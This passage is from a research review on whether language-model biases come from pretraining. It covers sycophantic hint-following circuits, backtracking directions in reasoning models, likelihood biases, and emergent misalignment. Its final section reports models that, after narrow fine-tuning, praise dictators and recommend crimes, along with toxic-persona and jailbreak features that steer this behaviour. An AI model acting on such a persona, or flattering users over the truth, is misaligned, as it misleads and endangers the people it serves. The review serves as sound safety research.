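There is evidence for the usual explanation of sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described pairs of answers using 23 features and estimated which features predicted the answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern in three sets of preference data. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

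Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how such a preference changes a model. Training first fits a reward to people's choices, then shifts the model toward answers with higher rewards. For a small amount of this training, agreement with the user changes in proportion to the covariance between agreement and reward in the model's answers before the training. If an answer either agrees or doesn't, the covariance is

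covariance = p × (1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when not agreeing)

where p is the original share of answers that agree. If the model agrees 40% of the time and agreement raises the average reward from 1.0 to 1.2, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, so agreement increases. If the model never agrees, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

The formula therefore explains how an existing tendency grows, and the heads from pretraining can explain why the tendency exists. Neither explains why susceptibility rises in the last training stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, where the reward depends on correct answers instead of human approval. Perhaps training on checkable problems rewards close attention to everything in the prompt, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

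Preference training also adds less sycophancy than the usual explanation implies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy after each training stage in three model families. The preference stage increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Base models scored 41% to 53% on a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings and accepting doubtful premises. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any preference training, they scored 75% to 84%.

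The origin of sycophancy seems to depend on its kind. Yao and colleagues found that base models usually kept their answer when the user objected without suggesting another, as in "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that in Llama, only four of the ten strongest early heads for such objections were also among the ten strongest for stated opinions. Heads formed in pretraining therefore explain following a suggested answer well, but they explain giving in to an objection less well, and nobody has connected them to flattery.

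### What the heads were first for

The fact that the heads existed before post-training doesn't tell us what they originally did. Chen, Ying and colleagues found two clues. None of the ten opinion heads met their criteria for *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Eight of the ten also mattered most when the user described an answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The heads therefore do more than copy a letter or a word.

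These heads may track which answer someone in the text has endorsed. This would help predict text, since a person who writes "I think the answer is B" will probably choose B a few lines later. If so, an assistant that follows a misleading hint is making an error that would have been a correct prediction in pretraining.

The eight-head circuit may be more specific to multiple choice. When Gupta and colleagues patched their circuit on open questions, they restored 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with at most 7.1% when they patched random heads. In Llama, they restored 4 of 56, one more than with the best random set. Chen, Ying and colleagues found largely the same opinion heads on open questions, but they measured whether the same heads had the largest effects, which can be true even if patching them seldom changes the final answer.

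Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a useful form of deference to the prompt. They gave models passages that contradicted facts the models had memorised and trained them to follow the passages. On one test, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen-2.5-1.5B followed the passage from 59% to 96%. Seven of the eight most important heads were the same before and after DPO, and the model used none of the eight on a task that required recalling facts. The starting model had already been trained as an assistant, so the heads may have formed after pretraining.

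Following a passage and following a hint may depend on the same heads. To test this, a researcher could locate the heads for each in one base model, ablate the heads for hints, and see whether the model stops using passages. If it does, the heads might have formed to take information from the prompt in general.

None of these studies includes an origin comparison. Every model was pretrained on ordinary text, in which a stated answer is usually informative. To test whether this causes caving, a researcher could pretrain two small models on dialogues with quiz questions. The first speaker's suggestion would usually match the later answer in one model's dialogues, but only by chance in the other's. Both models would then train on the same 200 assistant examples. If the first model caved more, and patching the opinion heads removed the difference, its caving would be an inherited bias.

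### When the hint is right

A user's suggestion is often correct, so a good repair would make a model resist wrong hints and still benefit from correct ones. Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the hint to a tenth of its strength in every layer of Gemma-2-2b. With a wrong hint, the model then gave the hinted answer 31% of the time, down from 84%, compared with 14% without a hint. With a correct hint, accuracy fell from 98% to 67%, compared with 57% when the model could not attend to the hint at all. In both cases, the change removed about three quarters of the hint's effect. In a smaller test on Llama, it removed 85% of the harm from wrong hints and 60% of the benefit from correct ones.

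Training the model to resist hints had much the same result. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin study four methods that train a model to behave the same with and without a hint. On questions the model got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The trained models also still used the circuit, since patching its heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints. Two of the methods made their repair mainly in earlier layers, which resembles what Jain and colleagues found in small models, where training made minor changes and left existing abilities intact.

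These repairs fail to separate the bias from the useful function because both depend on the same signal. The heads carry the option that the hint names, and following it is a mistake only when the hint is wrong. Ablating the circuit would therefore be a poor way to remove the bias, even if the bias did come from pretraining. The model needs some way to estimate how reliable the hint is.

Models can judge a hint by its source to some extent, since they give more weight to a professor's. But Gemma-2-2b still chose the hinted option 71% of the time when the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong". Models can also check a hint by working out the answer independently. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, its rate of caving to hints fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, which reasoning is less able to settle.

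## Reasoning models built on next-word prediction

Reasoning before answering made Tulu-3-8B much less likely to follow wrong hints on arithmetic. *Reasoning models* have had extra training to write out long reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In it, they often check a step or switch approaches. Developers train them either by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers or by *distillation*, which is fine-tuning on chains of thought that a stronger reasoning model wrote.

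Most reasoning models are first trained to predict the next word. Some researchers have looked inside them for parts of the base model that reasoning training reuses, while others have tested them for errors that next-word prediction would explain.

### A direction that comes before "Wait"

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B after distillation from R1, a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It often *backtracks*, which means that it writes something like "Wait", abandons its current approach and tries another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behaviour:

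1. They collected the distilled model's chains of thought on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the sentences in which it backtracked.
2. They gave this text to both the distilled model and the base model, and recorded the activations of each at layer 10.
3. They averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the model backtracked, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction for each model.
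4. They added each direction to each model's activations as it wrote, and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

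Ward and colleagues checked whether the direction simply promotes the word "wait". A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, so a direction that resembles the vector for "wait" makes that word more likely. The base model's direction at layer 10 did not resemble that vector. Directions from later layers did resemble the vectors for "wait" and "but", but they caused less backtracking. Adding the model's average activation, or directions for deduction and for setting up a problem, had much less effect than adding the layer 10 direction. Random noise also produced some extra uses of "wait", though far fewer.

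Because the same addition changes one model's behaviour and not the other's, the difference must lie in how the later layers respond to it. The representation existed before reasoning training, and the training seems to have connected it to a new behaviour. But the base model may already have a weak version of this connection. It rarely writes "Wait" in the middle of a solution, so an addition that is strong enough to change the distilled model's behaviour may be too weak to change the base model's. One could test this by showing the base model a few chains of thought before each problem.

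Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals behind backtracking, because it is active through most of the text and poorly predicts when the model will backtrack. They studied only one pair of models, and they did not ablate the direction, so it is unclear whether the distilled model needs it. Counting words is also a rough measure of backtracking. When the model was not steered, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences picked out by the word count as backtracking, but under the strongest steering it classified only 48% that way.

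*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a crosscoder on the same two models to find features that affect the word "wait". The crosscoder has a kind of penalty that can make old features look new, so any feature it assigns only to the distilled model needs a separate check.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. To test this, they built hybrids in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model decides when to steer it:

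1. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 entries, sorts the reasoning model's sentences into categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, the researchers train a direction that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.
3. As the hybrid writes, it compares the two models' choices. Where they differ, the autoencoder picks a category and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model.

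They then calculated how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, and a model trained from it by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%. The hybrid scored 95.5%:

(95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5) = 94%

Across three mathematical tests, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled models. Three of the reasoning models are based on Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easier to compare.

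| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The choice of direction matters. In two of the pairs with reinforcement learning, random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model, and adding the direction for a random category cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The hybrids for these models steered only 5% to 12% of tokens, so the base model produced most of the solution without steering.

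However, the hybrid gets more help than the word "when" suggests. The reasoning model runs alongside it and flags every point where its own output would differ, which may signal to the base model that a mistake is coming. The directions are also trained on the reasoning model's choices, so they could add something new as well as bring out an existing skill.

For the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, Venhoff and colleagues found almost no recovery (−3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% on the three tests). This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' results, since steering didn't make the base Llama model backtrack either. Distillation seems to have taught Llama a new behaviour that takes an old representation as its input, so finding the representation in the base model doesn't prove that the base model had the skill. Venhoff and colleagues add that low recovery could also mean their training failed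 to find the right directions.

### Old features after reinforcement learning

The distilled models and those trained by reinforcement learning also learned from different data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by training two copies of the same base model on the same mathematical problems, one with reinforcement learning and one by fine-tuning on worked solutions. They did this for two Qwen models and compared the copies using crosscoders.

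Most features contributed about equally to the base model and the trained copies. Fine-tuning added many features that the base model hardly used and dropped many old ones, while reinforcement learning added and dropped few. These crosscoders have the same kind of penalty. It may exaggerate the number of new features after fine-tuning, but it can't explain why reinforcement learning added so few.

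The fine-tuned copies also lost more of their general abilities. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Keeping old features is a drawback when they carry unwanted tendencies, and reinforcement learning can also strengthen those tendencies, as it did with hint-following in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2.

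Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved some scores in other subjects. To find out why, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right from five tests. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that became clearly more active on these questions in all five tests. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, and setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

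This is weaker evidence than it seems. The trained models had answered all these questions correctly and the base models had answered them all wrongly, so any disturbance could only move the scores in the expected direction. On a question with four options, a base model that switches at random from its wrong answer to another option will be right a third of the time, and only two of the ten gains were above 38%. The main results include no comparison with random features, which would show how much of the effect is due to disturbance alone. Qwen3-4B also began at 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what it would score by guessing among the five options, so some of its 50 features may help it handle the question format rather than reason about the questions.

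It is easy to mistake a feature that detects the typical wording of reasoning for one that detects reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of these features. None of the rest met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature either.

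They attribute this partly to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. Suppose a stock word such as "wait" has a strength of 1 along one direction, while the reasoning varies along 100 directions with a strength of about 0.1 in each. The two parts have the same total size, because 100 × 0.1² = 1². A penalty that shrinks every strength by 0.3, stopping at 0, leaves the word at 0.7 and reduces the reasoning to 0.

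Using rewards to identify features can mislead in a similar way. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), features that separated high-reward from low-reward answers mostly reflected whether the solution was complete. Of the high-reward answers, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward answers. Shi and colleagues avoided choosing features by particular words, but their method could still select features for completing an answer.

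### The order of states in a whole answer

Comparing features one at a time could miss a change in how they follow one another. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal activity over the whole answer. They recorded activations at the end of each sentence and fitted a statistical model with a few hidden *states* to them. Each state has its own rule for predicting the next activations and its own probabilities for which state comes next.

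The table gives the averages for each base model and the reasoning model built on it. The last column shows how much the switching between states differs from choosing the next state at random.

| Pair | Effective number of states | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
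| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The difference between base and reasoning models remained when Harrasse and colleagues used only problems that both models had solved. Shuffling the sentences destroyed most of the structure, so the structure depends on sentence order.

They regard the rise in the last column as the most consistent sign of reorganisation, but it adds little to the other two. A model that stays in its state with probability p, and otherwise moves to any of the other K − 1 states at random, has a distance of p − 1/K. For Qwen-14B, this gives

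base model: 0.78 − 1/3.00 = 0.45, compared with 0.43 measured

reasoning model: 0.77 − 1/5.80 = 0.60, compared with 0.58 measured

The same calculation comes within 0.02 of the measured value for all eight models. So the reasoning models use more states or stay in them longer, but these averages don't show that the models move between states in a more definite order.

Each model also wrote its own answers, so some of the differences may come from the text rather than the models. Giving both models the same text to read, as Ward and colleagues did, would help separate these two sources.

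The findings are weaker evidence against reuse than they first appear. A model that learned only when to use its old skills would also move through its states in a new pattern. Three of the four reasoning models are distilled and the fourth is QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues also found the most new learning in these kinds of model. Harrasse and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning stabilises structure that the base model already has. When they nudged base models towards the reasoning models' patterns, the base models solved some hard problems that they had consistently failed.

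### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

If reasoning models keep so much of the base model, they may also keep its preference for likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They compare this effect to back pain in humans, who walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

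One of their tasks was *rot-13*, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding it doesn't require judging whether a sentence is plausible, yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a shuffled order.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer given cipher) is proportional to P(cipher given answer) × P(answer)

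The first factor is how well the answer fits the cipher, and the second is how likely the answer is as text. Take a sentence from their tests that ends "a bridge of their owl", and suppose the model is slightly unsure of the last letter. With invented numbers:

owl: 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009

own: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

"Own" wins although it fits the cipher much less well, and GPT-4 did make this mistake. A model that decoded perfectly would give "own" a zero for the first factor, and the second would no longer matter. The bias should therefore shrink as a model gets better at a task, and return when the task gets harder. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that its errors resemble the result.)

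How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. When sorting numbers, GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which web text mentions at similar rates.

These errors are good candidates for an inherited bias, because McCoy and colleagues predicted them from the first task before testing for them. But they compared the same models on different questions, which is not an origin comparison.

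### The same test on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. It also tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers on all four tasks where they varied how likely the answer was.

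The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%, although it used far more tokens for the second letters. But when McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

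They suggest two possible causes. The model may be biased towards likely text as it writes each step of the chain of thought, or it may favour a line of reasoning because the answer it leads to looks plausible. They could not tell which because OpenAI did not reveal o1's chains of thought.

The effect therefore persisted after the reasoning training of 2024, but we can't infer its size in the models of 2026 from a model as old as o1-preview. Current models may decode these sentences almost perfectly, which would show that they are better at ciphers but not whether they still have the preference. Testing for the preference would require ciphers hard enough for them to make mistakes.

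### How to connect the direction to the bias

None of these studies links a reused direction to the preference for likely answers, but the two might be connected. Suppose that in the base model, the backtracking direction represents that the text so far is surprising. Reasoning training could use this direction to catch mistakes, since a surprising result is often a mistake. But a model that had correctly decoded "owl" might then write "Wait", reconsider, and settle on "own". This would also explain why unlikely answers take more tokens.

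The distilled Llama model would be suitable for testing this, because its chains of thought and activations are open to inspection. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) provides a ready design, with words in five groups from most to least likely, each enciphered with all 25 possible shifts. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how active the direction is just after the model has decoded a word correctly. It should be more active for unlikely words.
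2. Count how often the model writes the correct word in its chain of thought and then abandons it.
3. Ablate the direction and measure how much the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely words changes. Ablating random directions would serve as a control.

If ablation narrowed the gap by improving accuracy on unlikely words, at least part of the bias would depend on the direction. If accuracy fell equally for all words, backtracking would help with decoding but would not contribute to the bias. If nothing changed, the preference might directly affect the choice of each word, the first cause McCoy and colleagues suggest.

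To connect the bias to pretraining, the researcher would also need to compare models pretrained on different text. Two small models could train on the same text, except that pairs of common and rare words, such as "own" and "owl", would be swapped in the second model's copy. Both would then learn to decode ciphers and to backtrack from the same examples, made of random letters so that they contain no information about which words are common. If the first model tended to turn "owl" into "own" and the second did the opposite, the error would be a bias inherited from pretraining. If ablating the backtracking direction in both models removed this difference, the reused direction would carry the bias.

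## Personas from pretraining and broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The errors in the earlier cases stayed close to their supposed source, such as an old clue in a picture or a preference for likely words. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found an example they named *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

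To count misaligned answers, another language model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish doesn't count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

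Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

### Training data as evidence about a character

The *persona selection model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed in 2026, offers an explanation for broad misbehaviour after narrow training. As Costa and Vicente (2026) summarise it in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, because text has many kinds of author. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the assistant towards characters who would write such code,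 and these characters also behave badly on other tasks.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the shift:

odds of a malicious character after an example = odds before × P(answer given malicious) / P(answer given helpful)

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 999. A malicious character adds a security flaw to 90% of its answers and a helpful one to 1%, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 90:

after one example: 1/999 × 90 = 0.09

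after two examples: 0.09 × 90 = 8.1

After two examples, the malicious character is eight times as likely as the helpful one. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, both characters supply it 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999. (The numbers are invented, and fine-tuning adjusts weights without carrying out this calculation.)

A programmer who is careless about security but otherwise decent would also explain the flawed code. If the model settles on a villain instead, pretraining must have made that explanation more available, presumably because bad traits tend to occur together in text. The model could inherit a bias in this way, since a correlation between traits in the first task's data would determine what it later learns from narrow data, much as a correlation between cows and grass determines what an image classifier relies on.

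### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in one of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset caused broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same areas had no such effect. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned, so losing refusal training can't be the main cause.

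They then looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
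3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction along these ten.
4. They read the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), particularly those that tell the model to play a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

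Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, satirical bad advice or descriptions of what not to do. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did. Fine-tuning on bad data therefore seems to draw on a mixture of personas that depends on the data.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, and it became broadly misaligned. The model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, the training may be drawing on something the model already represents.

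However, the method somewhat favours that conclusion. An autoencoder fitted before the bad fine-tuning can only describe the fine-tuned model using features the autoencoder already has. If fine-tuning had created a new feature, the ranking would have missed it or spread it over several old ones. Some crosscoders have the opposite problem and make old features look new.

Wang and colleagues also undid the misalignment quickly. After fine-tuning a model on insecure code, they trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which left almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice appears to have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully reversing the learned tendency to write insecure code.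 Jain and colleagues' small models likewise stopped using an ability they still had.

### Did the persona exist before the narrow training?

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an assistant with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. Such a set of directions is called a *subspace*.

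The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Directions for a formal or casual style overlapped across subjects even more, at 0.80, so such sharing is not specific to personas. But the persona directions overlapped little with the style directions (0.18), so they capture more than tone.

This shows that the subspace existed before the narrow training, but not that it came from pretraining, because the model had already been trained as an assistant. Nadaf acknowledges that post-training might have created or sharpened the subspace. Consistent with this, the subspace partly overlaps with a direction that tracks how strongly a model behaves like its usual assistant (average cosine similarity 0.57).

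In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developers had saved during pretraining. A base model doesn't follow instructions to be evil, so they described a character instead, as in "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. A *persona vector* is the average activation when the model writes in character minus the average when it writes as the opposite character. The researchers calculated vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters.

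Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding early vectors to the finished assistant shifted its behaviour in the expected direction, although later vectors had more effect.

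The representation was present early in pretraining but changed a good deal as training continued. The earliest vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, though this is well above chance. The content of the evil persona also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the early part of training.

In a second model, Apertus-8B, the researchers found the vectors in the earliest available copy, saved 1.4% of the way through pretraining. However, evil vectors from copies saved before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished Apertus assistant. The result is less robust for evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment, than for the other traits.

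Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune either model on narrow harmful data, so nobody has yet shown that the persona they traced is the one such training activates. A researcher could test this in OLMo-3 by taking the vector for evil from a checkpoint saved during pretraining, removing it throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and checking whether broad misalignment still develops.

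### Removing the persona and adding it

Nadaf did run such an experiment, though with the subspace from a finished assistant. *Projecting out* a direction u of length 1 removes the part of an activation h that lies along it:

new activation = h − (h · u) × u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Nadaf removed the persona subspace in this way at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, so that the model could not use those directions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

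| Treatment during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size projected out | 27.5% |

Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, had the opposite effect. At five increasing strengths, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned, and at least 98% remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no misalignment.

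Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar steering results with sparse autoencoders in four other models. Steering with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They picked about 30 candidate features per model by reading their descriptions, and a fifth of these could cause misalignment. Features drawn at random from the same lists almost never did. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned Gemma 2 9B reduced its misaligned answers to nearly 1%.

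Steering shows that a feature can cause misbehaviour, but a model might misbehave after fine-tuning for another reason. Nadaf's projection is more informative because misalignment failed to develop without the subspace. Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment. Either the trained model could produce misalignment in other ways, or the later intervention was weaker.

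Applying the projection during training also removed the behaviour the data were supposed to teach. The model gave the trained kind of bad advice 90% of the time without the projection and never with it. Both results come from the same alignment ratings, so the results are not independent. A model that could no longer represent any bad character would also produce both results, and Nadaf did not test whether this model could still write a villain's lines on request.

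The random control also has a weakness, because a random direction usually carries much less of a model's activity than one chosen for its large effect, even though the same number of directions was removed. A fairer comparison would remove an equally active subspace unrelated to personas. Nadaf is the only author, and all these measurements come from one model and one fine-tuning method. The evidence that this model uses the persona subspace is strong, but other researchers need to repeat the work.

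### Villains on the web

To find out what the features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 misalignment-causing features. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from a similar open collection. Many of the strongest matches described villains, often on fan pages, or stories of domination and control. Some were first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm were active on blogs and opinion pieces about many subjects.

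These documents are good evidence of what the features respond to now, but weaker evidence of which training text produced them, just as a label about Bible verses doesn't show how a neuron formed. A feature that developed from ordinary quarrels in novels might respond even more strongly to text about a supervillain.

Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the documents. They wrote a matching request for each document and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. In another version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new request and answer. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate, and the result for bad medical advice written by a language model.

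| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Cleaned-up human documents about villains and harm | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs inspired by those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human documents mostly made the model incoherent, and at a lower learning rate they caused even less misalignment. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the selected documents accounts for most of the effect of the synthetic pairs. This holds for Gemma 3, where the misalignment rate was 4.0% with pairs inspired by random documents and 10.4% with pairs inspired by the selected ones. It does not hold for Gemma 2, where the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%, so the content accounts for less than half of the effect.

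The personas could still have come from pretraining even though the human documents failed, because the text that builds a feature can differ from the text that leads a model to reuse it. A story about a villain teaches a base model how villains talk, but an assistant trained on that story may learn only to reply with stories. To change the assistant's own character, the data may have to show an assistant behaving badly. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that synthetic data attach an existing persona to the assistant's role.

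They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's wording made the difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on an online forum. Answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, which suggests that the format may be enough. The result also contradicts Vetter and colleagues' remark that nobody had produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human text.

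The most popular answers also caused misalignment, although less of it. This is odd, because a good chemistry answer gives little reason to infer a malicious author. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment and some incoherence when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human text. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the assistant's training in general, regardless of the character the data suggest.

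The earlier experiment with invented data, which varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, comes closest to an origin comparison, but it isn't one. The persona account makes a more specific prediction, about which traits occur together.

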